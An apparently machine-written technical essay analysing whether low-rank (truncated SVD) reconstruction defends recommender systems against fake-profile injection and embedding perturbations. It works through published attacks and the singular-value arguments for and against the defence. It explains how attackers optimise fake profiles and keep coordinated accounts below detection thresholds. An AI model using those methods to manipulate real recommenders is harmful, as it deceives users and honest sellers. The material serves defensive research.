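# Low-rank approximation as a defence against adversarial perturbations in recommender systems

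## Recommendation from a rating matrix, and how it is attacked

A recommender system predicts which products, films or places a person will like and shows them a short list. Most such systems learn from the recorded behaviour of all their users, so anyone who can open a few accounts can influence what other users see. One proposed defence, low-rank approximation, rebuilds the record of behaviour from its strongest patterns and discards the rest, in the hope that the discarded part contains the manipulation.

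The record is a *user-item matrix*, a table with one row per user and one column per item, whose cells hold ratings or clicks. Most cells are blank. MovieLens 100K, a collection of film ratings that researchers often use for testing, holds 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, so about 94% of the table is empty. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of almost 99% for the Netflix collection.

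*Collaborative filtering* predicts a person's missing ratings from other people's ratings. Some methods find the users whose rows most resemble yours and use their ratings to fill in your blanks. Others first compress the table into a short list of numbers for each user and each item. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2020) groups these as latent-factor models. A toy table with two thrillers and two comedies shows how the compression works.

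| | Thriller A | Thriller B | Comedy C | Comedy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| User 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| User 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| User 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

*Matrix factorization* learns a vector, called an *embedding*, for every user and every item, and predicts a rating as the inner product of the two. In this example, two-number vectors nearly suffice. Users 1 and 2 can have the vector (4, 1), users 3 and 4 the vector (1, 4), the thrillers (1, 0) and the comedies (0, 1). The prediction for user 1 on thriller A is then 4 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4, one star below the actual rating, and every prediction for a comedy is exact. If user 4 had never rated comedy D, training would fit the vectors to only the fifteen known cells. The best-fitting two-number vectors would still predict a 4 for the blank, since user 4 agrees with user 3 about everything else.

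### Singular values and the rank cut

The *singular value decomposition* (SVD) splits any fully filled matrix M into a sum of simple patterns:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each u contains one number per user, and each v contains one number per item. All these vectors have length one, and the u's are at right angles to one another, as are the v's. The *singular value* σ measures a pattern's strength, and by convention the patterns are listed from strongest to weakest. The *rank* r of the matrix is the number of patterns with a strength above zero.

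The toy table has rank 3, with singular values 10, 6 and 2. The strongest pattern puts 2.5, the average rating, in every cell. The second adds 1.5 where users rate their preferred genre and subtracts 1.5 elsewhere. The weakest adds or subtracts 1 in the four cells where users 1 and 2 rate thrillers, because user 1 prefers A and user 2 prefers B. Since the patterns are at right angles, their squared singular values add up to 100 + 36 + 4 = 140, the sum of the squares of all sixteen ratings. The weakest pattern accounts for about 3% of that total.

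A *truncated SVD*, or rank cut, keeps the k strongest patterns and drops the others. With k = 2, the toy table becomes the same table of 4s and 1s that the two-number vectors produced. The Eckart–Young theorem, published by Carl Eckart and Gale Young in 1936, guarantees that no other matrix of rank k or less is closer to the original in squared error. This error equals the sum of the squared singular values of the dropped patterns. In the example it is 2² = 4, because four cells are each off by one star.

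In this theorem, "closest" means closest to the table as it stands, including any fake rows, and patterns are ordered only by size, whatever their origin. The pattern that the cut removed from the toy table came from honest ratings and was the only thing that distinguished user 1 from user 2. A recommender trained on the rebuilt table can therefore no longer tell which thriller to offer to which user. A rank cut can work as a defence only if there is some reason, beyond linear algebra, for dishonest ratings to form weak patterns and honest ones to form strong patterns.

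An SVD needs a number in every cell, so the usual practice is to fill the blanks with zeros. If a zero replaces user 4's missing rating of comedy D, the rank-2 reconstruction puts about 1.8 in that cell, whereas matrix factorization predicted 4. In a sparse table, the cut therefore removes weak patterns but also writes new values into cells where no one had given a rating.

The word "rank" also refers to two separate choices in this literature. The first is the number of patterns k kept when the data is truncated before training, and the second is the number of entries d in each embedding the model then learns. A model with embeddings of length d can only produce a table of predictions of rank d or less, so every matrix factorization is a kind of low-rank method, with or without a defence in front of it. On a completely filled table, with plain squared error and no other constraint, choosing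 d = k gives exactly the truncated SVD. On a real table the two differ, because the model fits the known cells, often with weights and penalties, while the SVD fits the zeros as well. The two numbers can also be set independently. *Low-rank Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks in Recommender Systems*, by Entezari and Papalexakis, includes experiments that combine truncation at ranks from 10 to 200 with models whose embeddings have 20 to 120 entries.

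### Fake profiles

In a *profile injection* attack, also known as shilling or data poisoning, the attacker registers fake users. Each fake profile contains ratings for a *target item*, which the attacker wants to promote or demote, and for *filler items*, which make the profile resemble a real person's. Some attackers have no target and want only to ruin the recommendations, for instance to drive users to a competitor. The attacker controls every cell in the rows he adds, but he can only add ratings to an item's column, not change the genuine ones already in it.

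Burke, Mobasher and colleagues give a small example in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*. A recommender predicts how much Alice would like a certain book, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of seven genuine users, the one whose ratings correlate best with hers (0.97) gave the book a 0, so a recommender that copies the nearest neighbour predicts a 0. The book's author then adds five profiles that imitate existing users and give the book the top score. One of them matches Alice's ratings perfectly, so the prediction changes to 1. Using the three nearest neighbours does not help, because two of them are now fake.

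That attacker knew the ratings in the database exactly. The classic attacks get by with much less.

In a *random attack*, each fake user gives the target item the highest or lowest score and draws its filler ratings at random around the mean rating of the whole dataset. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) used a normal distribution with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 1.1 for film ratings, and added between 25 and 100 fake users. These users rated every film in the system, because the neighbour methods under attack give less weight to similarity between users who have rated few films in common. An *average attack* instead draws each filler rating around that item's mean. This requires more knowledge, though many sites display average ratings. Burke and colleagues report that Lam and Riedl found the average attack significantly more effective than the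 random attack.

A *bandwagon attack* includes popular items among the fillers, so that the fake profiles have something in common with many real users. A *love/hate attack* uses only the highest and lowest ratings. Cheng and colleagues describe a version for promotion, with the target at the maximum and all fillers at the minimum. The textbook slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* instead treat it as a demotion attack, with the target at the minimum and the fillers at the maximum, and add that the reverse does not work for promotion.

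All four follow a fixed recipe, and a recipe leaves a signature that a detector can learn. More recent attackers (in the literature, at least) treat the fake ratings as unknowns and compute them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write the problem with one optimisation inside another:

choose D_fake to maximise G(D, D_fake, Θ\*), where Θ\* minimises L(D, D_fake)

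D is the genuine data, and L is the loss that the recommender minimises in ordinary training on genuine and fake ratings together. Θ\* is the embeddings that this training produces, and G measures the attacker's gain, such as how high the target ranks. The attacker starts with some fake profiles, trains a recommender on the mixture, measures the gain, alters the profiles to increase it, and trains again. He rarely has access to the real system, so he usually does this on a surrogate model of his own. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier methods saved effort by holding the recommender's parameters fixed while adjusting the fake profiles, which can give a badly wrong estimate of the threat because the parameters change when the recommender trains on the poisoned data.

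An attacker can also disguise fake profiles by using a generative adversarial network to give them ratings distributed like those of real users. Such a network is a pair of models, one that produces fakes and one that is trained to distinguish them from real samples. The main experiments on low-rank defences use an attack by Tang and colleagues (2020) that relies on a surrogate model and an attack by Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2019) that starts from a generative adversarial network.

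Researchers disagree somewhat about how many fake users are realistic. Attack papers often assume fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, and Wang and colleagues consider even that considerably expensive for a real attacker. They also describe an attack that injects a single user. Cheng and colleagues set the number of fakes at 20% of the training users when they tested attacks with their own software library. A defence that relies on the fakes being a small minority faces very different problems at 1% and at 20%.

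There is little field evidence to settle the question. Van Roy and Yan describe a case, reported in 2002, in which someone manipulated Amazon's collaborative filtering so that it recommended a sex manual for gay men to people who looked at a spiritual guide by a well-known evangelist. They acknowledge that the motive may not have been commercial. Seminario cautions that researchers had not studied such attacks "in the wild" and had relied on laboratory models of malicious users' behaviour.

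### Perturbed embeddings

Another line of research leaves the ratings alone and alters the learned vectors directly. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, define the *embedding perturbation* as the change Δ that does the most damage within a fixed budget ε:

maximise L(Θ + Δ) subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

Θ contains all user and item embeddings, and L is again the training loss. The simplest method takes one step of length ε in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Iterative methods take several smaller steps and recompute the direction after each, while keeping every number within ε of its original value.

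Adversarial perturbation comes from image recognition, where an attacker can shift each pixel by an amount too small to see. Ratings and clicks can't be changed so slightly, since a click is either there or not, so researchers perturbed the embeddings, which are continuous. He et al. (2018) compared worst-case with random changes to the parameters of a matrix factorization model and measured nDCG, a score that is higher when relevant items appear near the top of the list. Deldjoo et al. quote that work as finding a loss of 21.2% from worst-case changes and 1.6% from random ones, while Anelli et al. quote 55% and 10% for a budget of ε = 1. The figures differ, but in both accounts the worst-case change does several times the harm of a random one.

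An outside user cannot change the parameters of a running system, however. Anelli and colleagues perturb them to test whether the trained embeddings are so sensitive that a small shift, perhaps from an update after new users join, would spoil the recommendations. They state that their scenario does not involve an intruder who changes the model's parameters. Developers also expose a model to such perturbations during training to make it more robust. Cheng and colleagues object that small changes to parameters do not match how poisoning happens.

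The two threats are connected because false ratings move embeddings when the model trains on them. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) uses this movement to detect attacks. But the attacker can move the embeddings only through the ratings, so he cannot choose any Δ he likes. Federated recommenders are a partial exception, because users' devices do part of the training. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which a participant uploads poisoned gradients, the update directions that the server combines into the shared model. In other recommenders, a defence that withstands perturbed embeddings still needs to be tested against fake users.

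### Measuring an attack and a defence

The natural measure of a promotion attack's success is the *target hit ratio*, the share of users whose list of K recommendations contains a target item. Older work often measured the shift in the target's predicted rating instead. Lam and Riedl explain that this can mislead, because a better score for the item in 500th place makes no difference to a user who looks only at the top ten.

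*Overall accuracy* measures how well the system predicts users' genuine choices. Researchers hide some of each user's real ratings or clicks, train the system on the rest, and check how many of the hidden items it recommends. Recall at K is the fraction of hidden items that appear in the top-K lists. The overall hit ratio at K is the fraction of users whose list contains at least one of their hidden items. Papers use "HR" for both this and the target hit ratio, although a defender wants the overall hit ratio to be high and the target hit ratio to stay unchanged under attack.

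The standard measure for rating prediction is the *root mean square error*, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true ratings over all test pairs. In the toy table, the rank-2 cut left a total squared error of 4 over sixteen cells, so the root mean square error is √(4/16), or half a star.

Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of an attack. Lam and Riedl expected that an attack on a few items would leave the average error almost unchanged, and Burke and colleagues cite their results as confirmation. An operator who monitors only accuracy may therefore miss an attack, and accuracy results alone do not show that a defence stopped one.

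The target hit ratio can also mislead if it is measured only on attacked data. Suppose that a target reaches 10% of users before an attack and 14% after it, and that a defence brings the figure down to 11%. A common score for defences, which Cheng and colleagues call RI, gives the share of the attack's effect that the defence removed, here 1 − (11 − 10)/(14 − 10) = 75%. But suppose that on clean data with the same defence, the target reaches only 7% of users. The attack then still adds four percentage points, as it did without the defence. The defence has merely made the item less visible whether or not there is an attack, which harms an honest seller when there is none. A fair test therefore needs four runs, with and without the defence on clean and on attacked data. It also needs overall accuracy from each run, partly to show how the defence affects recommendations when there is no attack.

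The proposed defence rebuilds the attacked user-item matrix from its strongest patterns before training. A variant instead restricts the learned embeddings to the directions of those patterns. Entezari and Papalexakis reason that fake users are few and have to resemble real ones to escape notice, so their influence should be small compared with that of real users and should fall mainly in the weak patterns that a low-rank approximation discards.

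## When cutting the rank removes an injected signal

The argument of Entezari and Papalexakis has five steps when written out in full. Entezari's doctoral thesis, *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks With Low-Rank Factorization* (2021), also applies most of them to images and graphs.

1. An attacker has to stay unnoticed.
2. His changes to the data are therefore small.
3. Small changes have small singular values.
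4. A rank cut discards patterns with small singular values, and the attack with them.
5. What remains still serves honest users, without the promotion.

This reasoning follows an example from image recognition, where compression that discards fine detail also discards much of an attacker's noise. Entezari looks for an equivalent in other kinds of data. An attacker who alters a network tries to preserve the usual number of links per node, and one who attacks a recommender tries to preserve the usual distribution of ratings. On this view, the need to avoid detection limits how much either attacker can change.

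The claim that an attacker must stay unnoticed rests on an assumption about what the operator checks. Some attackers work hard to make profiles realistic, as with the generative adversarial network in *Adversarial Recommendation* (2018). But a profile is realistic if it passes inspection on its own. If an attacker copies one genuine user's history 131 times and adds the target item to each copy, every copy looks like a real user, and the distribution of ratings within it is almost exactly right. The copies are conspicuous only when compared with each other, and their similarity produces a strong pattern in the matrix. So the disguise that the argument relies on does not by itself keep the singular values small.

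### The calculation for graphs

Entezari's thesis includes a calculation for graphs that supports the middle of the argument. A graph is a set of nodes, such as scientific papers, with links between some of them, such as citations. Its adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, and a 1 wherever two nodes are linked. A graph neural network can predict a paper's subject from these links and the words in each paper. Nettack, an attack by Zügner and colleagues, changes the graph around one target node to make the network misclassify that node.

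Let δA be the attacked adjacency matrix minus the original one. If the attacker changes n links at the target node, δA has n entries of 1 or −1 in that node's row, the same entries in its column, and zeros everywhere else. The row has length √n, and the largest singular value of δA is also √n. Nettack changes d + 2 links at a node that has d links to begin with, so the attack's largest singular value is √(d + 2). Entezari reasons that a cut at rank k eliminates the attack if this number is smaller than σₖ, the smallest singular value that the cut retains:

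√(d + 2) < σₖ, or equivalently d < σₖ² − 2

For a paper with seven links, the attacker makes nine changes, which together have a singular value of 3. Any rank cut with σₖ above 3 should remove them.

Most papers have few links, so the condition usually holds. Entezari fitted a power law to the number of links per node and estimated that, at rank 10, only 0.13% of nodes in the citation network CiteSeer and 0.37% in a network of political blogs have σₖ² links or more. Experiments with Nettack fit the prediction quite well. On CiteSeer, the attack reduced the neural network's accuracy on target nodes from 83% to 2%. When Entezari cut the attacked matrices to rank 10 and retrained the neural network, its accuracy on those nodes was 64%.

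*Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (Shah, Beutel and colleagues, 2014), a study of purchased followers and reviews, contains the proof behind √n. Suppose s fake accounts all rate the same c items, which fills an s × c block of the matrix with ones. Multiplying the block by its transpose gives an s × s table with c in every cell. Each row of that table adds up to cs, so the table's largest eigenvalue is cs and the block's singular value is √(cs). A single row of n ones is the case s = 1 and c = n, which gives √n.

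Shah and colleagues used this formula to show how attackers could evade fraud detectors. Many detectors of the time examined only the k strongest patterns, so they missed a block with a singular value below σₖ. In the Netflix data, with every rating replaced by a 1, σ₁₀₀ was 243.4. An attacker with 240 accounts could therefore rate the same 240 films from each account without appearing in the top 100 patterns. In Amazon's reviews, σ₅₀ was 141.6, which left room for 140 fake reviews on each of 140 products, although the average product had only 12.5 reviews. Missing the block is a weakness in a detector but helps Entezari's defence, because a recommender trained on the rebuilt matrix never receives the discarded block.

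They also tested the threshold by adding fake blocks to the Amazon data and filling half the cells of each at random. The largest singular value of a half-filled square block is about half its number of accounts. A block of 400 accounts and 400 products therefore has a singular value near 200, which is above σ₅₀, and it stood out in a plot of the strong patterns. A 100 by 100 block has a singular value near 50, and its accounts appeared at the origin of the plot, among many honest users who also had little connection to either plotted pattern.

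The theory behind this comparison assumes that the fake block is disconnected, meaning that the fake accounts rate only the attacker's customers and no honest user rates those customers. The singular values of the whole matrix are then those of the honest part and the block combined, and a cut at k removes the block if its values all come after position k in the sorted list. Disconnection is a reasonable simplification for someone who sells followers, since the buyer mainly wants a higher count. But Nettack alters links between existing nodes, and fake profiles in a recommender contain filler items that real users have rated. Their patterns mix with the honest ones, so comparing √n with σₖ becomes a rule of thumb.

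### Two theorems without that assumption

Two classical theorems apply to attacks that overlap with honest data. Let M be the honest user-item matrix, with an extra row of zeros for each fake user, and let E be a matrix of the same size that contains only the fake ratings. The recommender receives M + E. The *strength* of the attack, written ‖E‖, is the largest singular value of E.

Weyl's inequality limits how far singular values can move:

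|σᵢ(M + E) − σᵢ(M)| ≤ ‖E‖ for every i

An attack of strength 5 can raise or lower any singular value in the list by at most 5. This bound applies only to the sizes of the patterns, but an attacker who wants to promote an item cares about their contents.

Wedin's theorem deals with the contents. Let V hold the item sides of the k strongest honest patterns and U their user sides, and let θ be the largest angle by which the attack tilts the space that either set spans. In the version in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), if ‖E‖ is smaller than the gap σₖ − σₖ₊₁ between the last honest pattern kept and the first one dropped, then

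sin θ ≤ √2 · max(‖EᵀU‖, ‖EV‖) / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖)

Here all the singular values belong to M. The retained patterns rotate little if the attack is weak compared with the gap. The numerator measures how much the fake ratings overlap with the honest patterns. For injected profiles, EᵀU is zero because honest patterns have zeros in the fake users' rows and E has zeros in everyone else's. The numerator then depends only on ‖EV‖, which measures how much the fake profiles follow honest users' preferences among items.

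The theorem is most useful when the singular values drop sharply. *Optimality of Gradient-MUSIC for spectral estimation* (2025) applies it to signals with exactly s components. Without noise, all singular values after the s-th are zero, so the gap equals σₛ. A rating matrix usually has no such drop. In the Netflix data, Shah and colleagues measured σ₅₀ = 309.7 and σ₁₀₀ = 243.4, so the average step between neighbouring singular values in that range is (309.7 − 243.4)/50, or about 1.3. A single fake profile with two ratings has a strength of √2, or about 1.4. At an average step, even the smallest plausible attack therefore fails Wedin's condition, and the theorem guarantees neither that the attack succeeds nor that it fails.

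The guarantee holds again if we assume that honest users' tastes form a matrix of rank exactly r. Wang and Xu (2012) make this assumption in *Stability of Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering* and obtain bounds that depend on the r-th singular value. Real users' tastes may not satisfy it.

### How strong 131 fake users can be

We can use numbers from the main test case to check whether small changes produce small singular values. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) used data from Gowalla, a service on which people recorded the places they visited. Each entry in the data matrix is 1 if the user visited the place and 0 otherwise. After users and places with fewer than 15 records were removed, the matrix covered 13,100 users and 14,000 places, and about 0.3% of its entries were 1. The attackers added 131 fake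 users, or 1% of the number of real users.

If each fake profile contains 50 visits, the attack adds 131 × 50 = 6,550 ones to a matrix that already has 13,100 × 14,000 × 0.003, or about 550,000. That is an increase of only about 1.2% overall. But the average place has 39 genuine visitors, so if the target is an average place and all 131 fake profiles visit it, the number of ones in its column more than quadruples.

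The strength of the attack depends on how much the profiles have in common. If all 131 are identical, they form a full block, and Shah and colleagues' formula gives a single singular value of √6550, about 81. If they share only the target, multiplying the fake rows by their transpose gives a 131 × 131 matrix with 50 on the diagonal, because each profile has 50 visits, and 1 elsewhere, because each pair has one place in common. Its largest eigenvalue is 50 + 130 = 180, so the largest singular value is √180, about 13.4. Profiles with nothing in common have 131 equal singular values of √50, about 7.1.

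To see whether a cut would remove these patterns, one needs to know how large σₖ can be in a matrix of this size. In a table of zeros and ones, the squared singular values add up to the number of ones. Each of the first k squares is at least σₖ², so

k · σₖ² ≤ 550,000

σₖ can exceed 81 only while k is below about 84, because its square has to exceed 6,550. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases. In one of them the fakes share five places, because Tang and colleagues promoted five targets at once.

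| What the 131 profiles share | Largest singular value | Other singular values | σₖ can be larger only if k is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 places | 81 | none | 84 |
| Five target places | 26.5 | 130 of 6.7 | 790 |
| One target place | 13.4 | 130 of 7 | 3,060 |
| Nothing | 7.1 | 130 of 7.1 | 11,000 |

These figures are calculated from the dataset's published size, not measured in an experiment. They assume 50 visits per fake, a single SVD of the whole matrix with zeros in the blanks, and the full dataset. Tang and colleagues trained on 80% of it, which would lower every limit in the last column by a fifth. The limits are also generous because they would be reached only if the first k singular values were equal. For Netflix's 99 million ratings, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 1,400 for σ₅₀, but Shah and colleagues measured 310. Real data usually has a few very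 strong patterns and a long tail of weaker ones, so a coordinated attack probably rises above σₖ at much lower ranks than those in the table.

Entezari and Papalexakis cut the whole Gowalla matrix at ranks as high as 3,500 and 5,000. At rank 3,500, the calculation also gives a minimum for how much of the injected signal survives. The rebuilt matrix equals the attacked matrix minus the dropped part, and the strength of the dropped part is the first singular value beyond the cut. That value is at most √(557,000/3,501), or about 12.6, where the 557,000 visits include the fake ones. The fake users' rows can lose no more than this, so if the profiles are identical, at least 68 of the 81 remains, whatever the honest data looks like. If the profiles share only the five targets, nearly 14 of the 26.5 remains. For profiles with one shared target, the guaranteed remainder is less than 1, and for disjoint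 profiles nothing is guaranteed to remain.

Entezari and Papalexakis nevertheless measured a lower target hit ratio at rank 3,500, along with lower overall accuracy. The hit ratio may have fallen because their fake profiles were less coordinated than identical copies, or because of some other effect of the reconstruction. They caution that the lower hit ratio cannot be attributed to attacks occupying the weak patterns, because the reconstruction also adds ratings that were not in the data.

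Tang and colleagues note that fake user profiles made by fixed recipes are highly correlated and sometimes form clusters of their own. These clusters were visible when they plotted the embeddings of fakes with random fillers. The fakes they had optimised on a surrogate did not cluster in the embeddings of a matrix factorization model, and the popularity of the places in their profiles was close to normal. The same fakes looked suspicious in the internal representation of a different recommender, a variational autoencoder, so optimisation had evidently hidden the coordination from one model but not entirely from the other.

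A plot by Entezari and Papalexakis counts more strongly against the claim that attacks sit in the weak patterns. They projected the real Gowalla users and the fakes onto the first two principal components, which are the strongest patterns left after subtracting each column's average, and the fakes separated visibly from the real users. If the attack were confined to weak patterns, the fakes should have been near the origin with the many real users who follow neither component, as in Shah and colleagues' small block. The plot would be weaker evidence if the components came from a reduced sample in which fakes made up a larger share. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a cut at rank 3,500 removes the fakes because they are faint, since that cut keeps thousands of patterns beyond the first two.

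The defence works best against disjoint profiles because their singular values are small and equal, at 7.1 each. But the row of any honest user with 50 visits also has length 7.1, and the average Gowalla user has 42 visits. A cut that discards these fakes therefore treats real users with equally unusual habits similarly.

### A cut that spreads the promotion

Even if an attack is weak enough to pass every test so far, the rebuilt matrix may not serve honest users. For example, a system might have two items, a popular one P and a target T. One hundred honest users have rated P and nobody has rated T. The attacker then adds ten fake users who rate both.

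| | P | T |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 100 honest users | 1 | 0 |
| Each of 10 fake users | 1 | 1 |

The honest part has a single pattern, with singular value √100 = 10. The fake part is a full block of ten users and two items, so its singular value is √20, about 4.5. Because this is well below 10, Entezari's rule predicts that truncating to rank 1 will remove the attack.

To find the strongest pattern in the attacked matrix, we multiply its transpose by the matrix. The product gives the number of users who rated each item and each pair of items: 110 for P, 10 for T, and 10 for both.

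| | P | T |
|---|---|---|
| P | 110 | 10 |
| T | 10 | 10 |

The eigenvalues of this table are about 111.0 and 9.0, so the attacked matrix has singular values of about 10.5 and 3.0. The item side of the stronger pattern is v = (0.995, 0.099). Without the attack it would have been (1, 0). A cut at rank 1 replaces each user's row by the multiple of v that is closest to it. For an honest user, whose row is (1, 0), the multiple is 0.995, and the rebuilt row is

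0.995 × (0.995, 0.099) = (0.990, 0.098)

The cut spreads the promotion of T from the ten fake users' rows across all 110 rows. Each honest user's entry for T rises from 0 to 0.098, while each fake user's entry falls from 1 to about 0.11. The total of T's column rises from 10 to nearly 11.

The largest singular value has moved from 10 to 10.5, well within the change of 4.5 that Weyl's inequality permits. Wedin's theorem bounds the sine of the tilt by √2 × √10/(10 − 4.5), or about 0.81, and the actual sine is 0.099 on the item side and 0.33 on the user side. But the item-side tilt is towards T, which is the promotion the attacker wanted. Even a small tilt can have a large effect on a ranked list, because the list depends on which of two nearly equal scores is higher.

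Comparing the rank cut's score with 0 is slightly unfair, because the 0 in the uncut matrix only records a missing rating, and a recommender has to score items that users have not rated. A simple recommender might give T a score of 10/110, about 0.091, for everyone else who rated P, because 10 of the 110 people who rated P also rated T. The rank cut produces almost the same number by almost the same inference. The example therefore shows that the cut generalises from the fake ratings just as a recommender does, and that a model trained on the rebuilt matrix uses this inference as if it were data. It does not show that a rank cut is worse than an undefended recommender.

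Genuine preferences can also outweigh the promotion. If 20 of the 100 honest users have rated another item, R, along with P, the rank-1 cut gives R a score of 0.20 and T a score of 0.09 for an honest user who has rated only P. Ten fakes are no longer enough to put T first, so the attacker would need more fakes or would have to attach T to an item with less competition than P.

A small change to the fake profiles reverses the result of the first example. Suppose the ten fakes rate T and an obscure item Q that no honest user has rated, instead of T and P. The attack still has rank 1 and a strength of 4.5, but its pattern is now disconnected from the honest one, so the cut at rank 1 keeps only the pattern for P and sets T to 0 for everyone. The cut removes the attack completely, but the attack would have failed without it. No honest user has rated an item in common with the fakes, so a method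 that works from shared ratings would not recommend T to any of them.

If there were 60 such fakes, their strength would be √120, about 11, and the cut would keep their pattern and drop the honest one. Honest users would then have 0 for both P and T. This would ruin the recommendations without promoting anything, so it would help only an attacker who wants to damage the service.

### Rank, strength and alignment

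Entezari's thesis calls Nettack "a high-rank attack", although the matrix of its link changes has rank 2. The phrase refers to where the attack appears in the list of singular values. When Entezari compared a graph's singular values before and after an attack on one node, they differed mainly far down the list. In the usual sense, the rank of an attack is almost the reverse of what the phrase suggests. The 131 identical profiles have rank 1 and are very strong, while the 131 disjoint ones have rank 131 and are weak. For a fixed number of fake ratings, the squared singular values have a fixed total, so concentrating an attack in fewer patterns makes those patterns stronger. It would be clearer to say that the defence is aimed at weak attacks.

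Whether a pattern made up only of fake users survives the cut depends on how its strength compares with σₖ. Strength is a poor guide to the pattern's effect on honest users. The two sets of ten fakes had identical strength, but T reached honest users only when the fakes had also rated P.

The remaining property is the *alignment* of an attack with honest taste. Wang and Xu split each fake profile into a part that honest patterns can reproduce and a part that they cannot. In the two-item example, the rating of P is the first part and the rating of T is the second. Neither part promotes the target alone. A profile that lies entirely within the retained honest patterns leaves the rebuilt rows of honest users unchanged. If a profile lies entirely outside them, the approximation either discards it or keeps it as a separate pattern that honest users have no share in. The tilt comes from profiles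 that combine the two parts, because they make the target vary together with items that honest users like.

When entries are zeros and ones, some overlap between fake and honest profiles is almost unavoidable. If the honest ratings form one connected network, the strongest honest pattern has a positive entry for every item that an honest user has rated. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which Shah and colleagues use in their proof. Any fake profile that includes one of these items therefore has some alignment with that pattern. Removing the fakes cleanly, as in the disconnected case, would require them to avoid every item that honest users have rated, including the target unless it is new.

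Attackers seek alignment deliberately. According to *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024), heuristic attacks aim to make fake users similar to real ones while making the target co-occur more often with selected items. The optimised attacks of Tang and colleagues appear to do the same without an explicit rule. These attacks raised the target's ranking in models that score by inner products and in one that scores by distance, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the fake users pull the target towards normal users in the embedding space. They also found that places with few visitors were harder to promote, and suggest that these start out farther from normal users. The filler ratings that make a fake profile resemble a real one can therefore weaken a low-rank defence. They supposedly keep the attack faint, as the argument for the defence requires, but they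 also connect the target to the patterns that a rank cut is designed to keep.

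## Experiments that rebuild the rating matrix at low rank

At the 2022 IEEE Big Data conference, Entezari and Papalexakis presented experiments in which they ran two published attacks on Gowalla visit records and MovieLens ratings, then compared recommendations with and without low-rank approximation. For hit ratios, they also tested each defence on clean data, so their tables cover the four conditions a fair test needs: clean and attacked data, each with and without a defence.

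### The two attacks

Tang and colleagues solve the nested optimisation problem described earlier, usually with a matrix factorization model as the surrogate. In each round they work out how a small change to each entry of the fake profiles would alter the attacker's loss, shift the entries in the direction that lowers it, and set each one back to 0 or 1. For a target item t, the loss is

L = − Σᵤ log( exp(rᵤₜ) / Σᵢ exp(rᵤᵢ) )

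where rᵤᵢ is the predicted score of item i for genuine user u. The fraction approaches 1 when the target's score is far above every other item's for that user, so the loss is lowest when the target leads everybody's list.

Working out the effect of each fake entry takes most of the computing effort. A matrix factorization model's predictions depend only on its embeddings, so a fake entry can affect them only by changing the embeddings during training. To calculate that effect exactly, the attacker has to store the embeddings from every training step and trace the effect back through all of them. Tang and colleagues found that tracing back through only the final steps still produces much of the attack's effect. On a synthetic dataset with 900 genuine users, 100 fake users and 300 items, the full calculation gave the target item a hit ratio of 0.568 in lists of ten, and tracing only the last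 5% of the steps gave 0.368. For Gowalla, they traced the last 10%.

The attack on Gowalla promoted five places at once, and a hit meant that at least one of them appeared in a user's list of 50. When the places were popular, 131 fake users raised the target hit ratio from 0.1014 to 0.1405 in a model of the same type as the surrogate. With five places from the less visited half of the catalogue, the ratio rose from 0.0005 to 0.0183. This increase is smaller, but it accounts for nearly all of those places' final exposure.

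Christakopoulou and Banerjee published the other attack in *Adversarial Attacks on an Oblivious Recommender* (2019). Their preprint, *Adversarial Recommendation*, describes the method in detail. They treat each MovieLens user's ratings as a 29-by-58 greyscale image, with one pixel for each of the 1,682 films, so that a generative adversarial network designed for images can learn to produce similar ones. They sample 64 fake profiles from the trained network, then adjust them to serve the attacker's aim.

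They assume that the attacker can retrain a copy of the recommender but cannot compute gradients through its training, so he estimates them by trial. He computes an SVD of the fake profiles, slightly strengthens one of the resulting patterns, retrains the recommender for a few iterations and records the change in his loss. He repeats this for the other leading patterns (only the top five in several of the experiments), adjusts all of them in the direction that lowers his loss, and rounds the ratings to whole numbers between 0 and 5.

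Before rounding, such an adjustment only strengthens or weakens patterns already in the fake profiles. The network's profiles also resemble real data in its strongest patterns, since the ten largest eigenvalues of the item correlation matrix were similar for real and generated users. Neither feature fits well with the idea that an attack lies in weak patterns, although a pattern that is strong among 64 fakes may still be weak next to those of 943 genuine users.

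Most of the attacks in the preprint push scores down. In one experiment, the attacker removed a user's top film from that user's ten recommendations for 53 of 55 users. Lowering a film's average predicted score among everyone who had not rated it was harder, and for 6 of 29 films the average did not fall. In these experiments, the attacker never tries to promote a chosen film to many users. Entezari and Papalexakis used the method to promote items, with a gradient step that maximises the target hit ratio, so they tested the defence against a variant of the attack whose strength the original experiments do not establish.

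### Whole-matrix cuts, patches and projected factors

Entezari and Papalexakis found that reducing the rank of the whole attacked matrix at once is slow when the matrix is large, because capturing its main structure takes a high rank. They report ranks of 3,500 and 5,000 on the Gowalla dataset.

Their faster alternative divides the matrix into small patches, cuts each patch to a low rank and puts the patches back together. A computer can process many patches in parallel. In their notation, [100, 90] means patches of size 100 cut to rank 90. They do not specify the shape of a patch, but size 100 most naturally means 100 users by 100 items.

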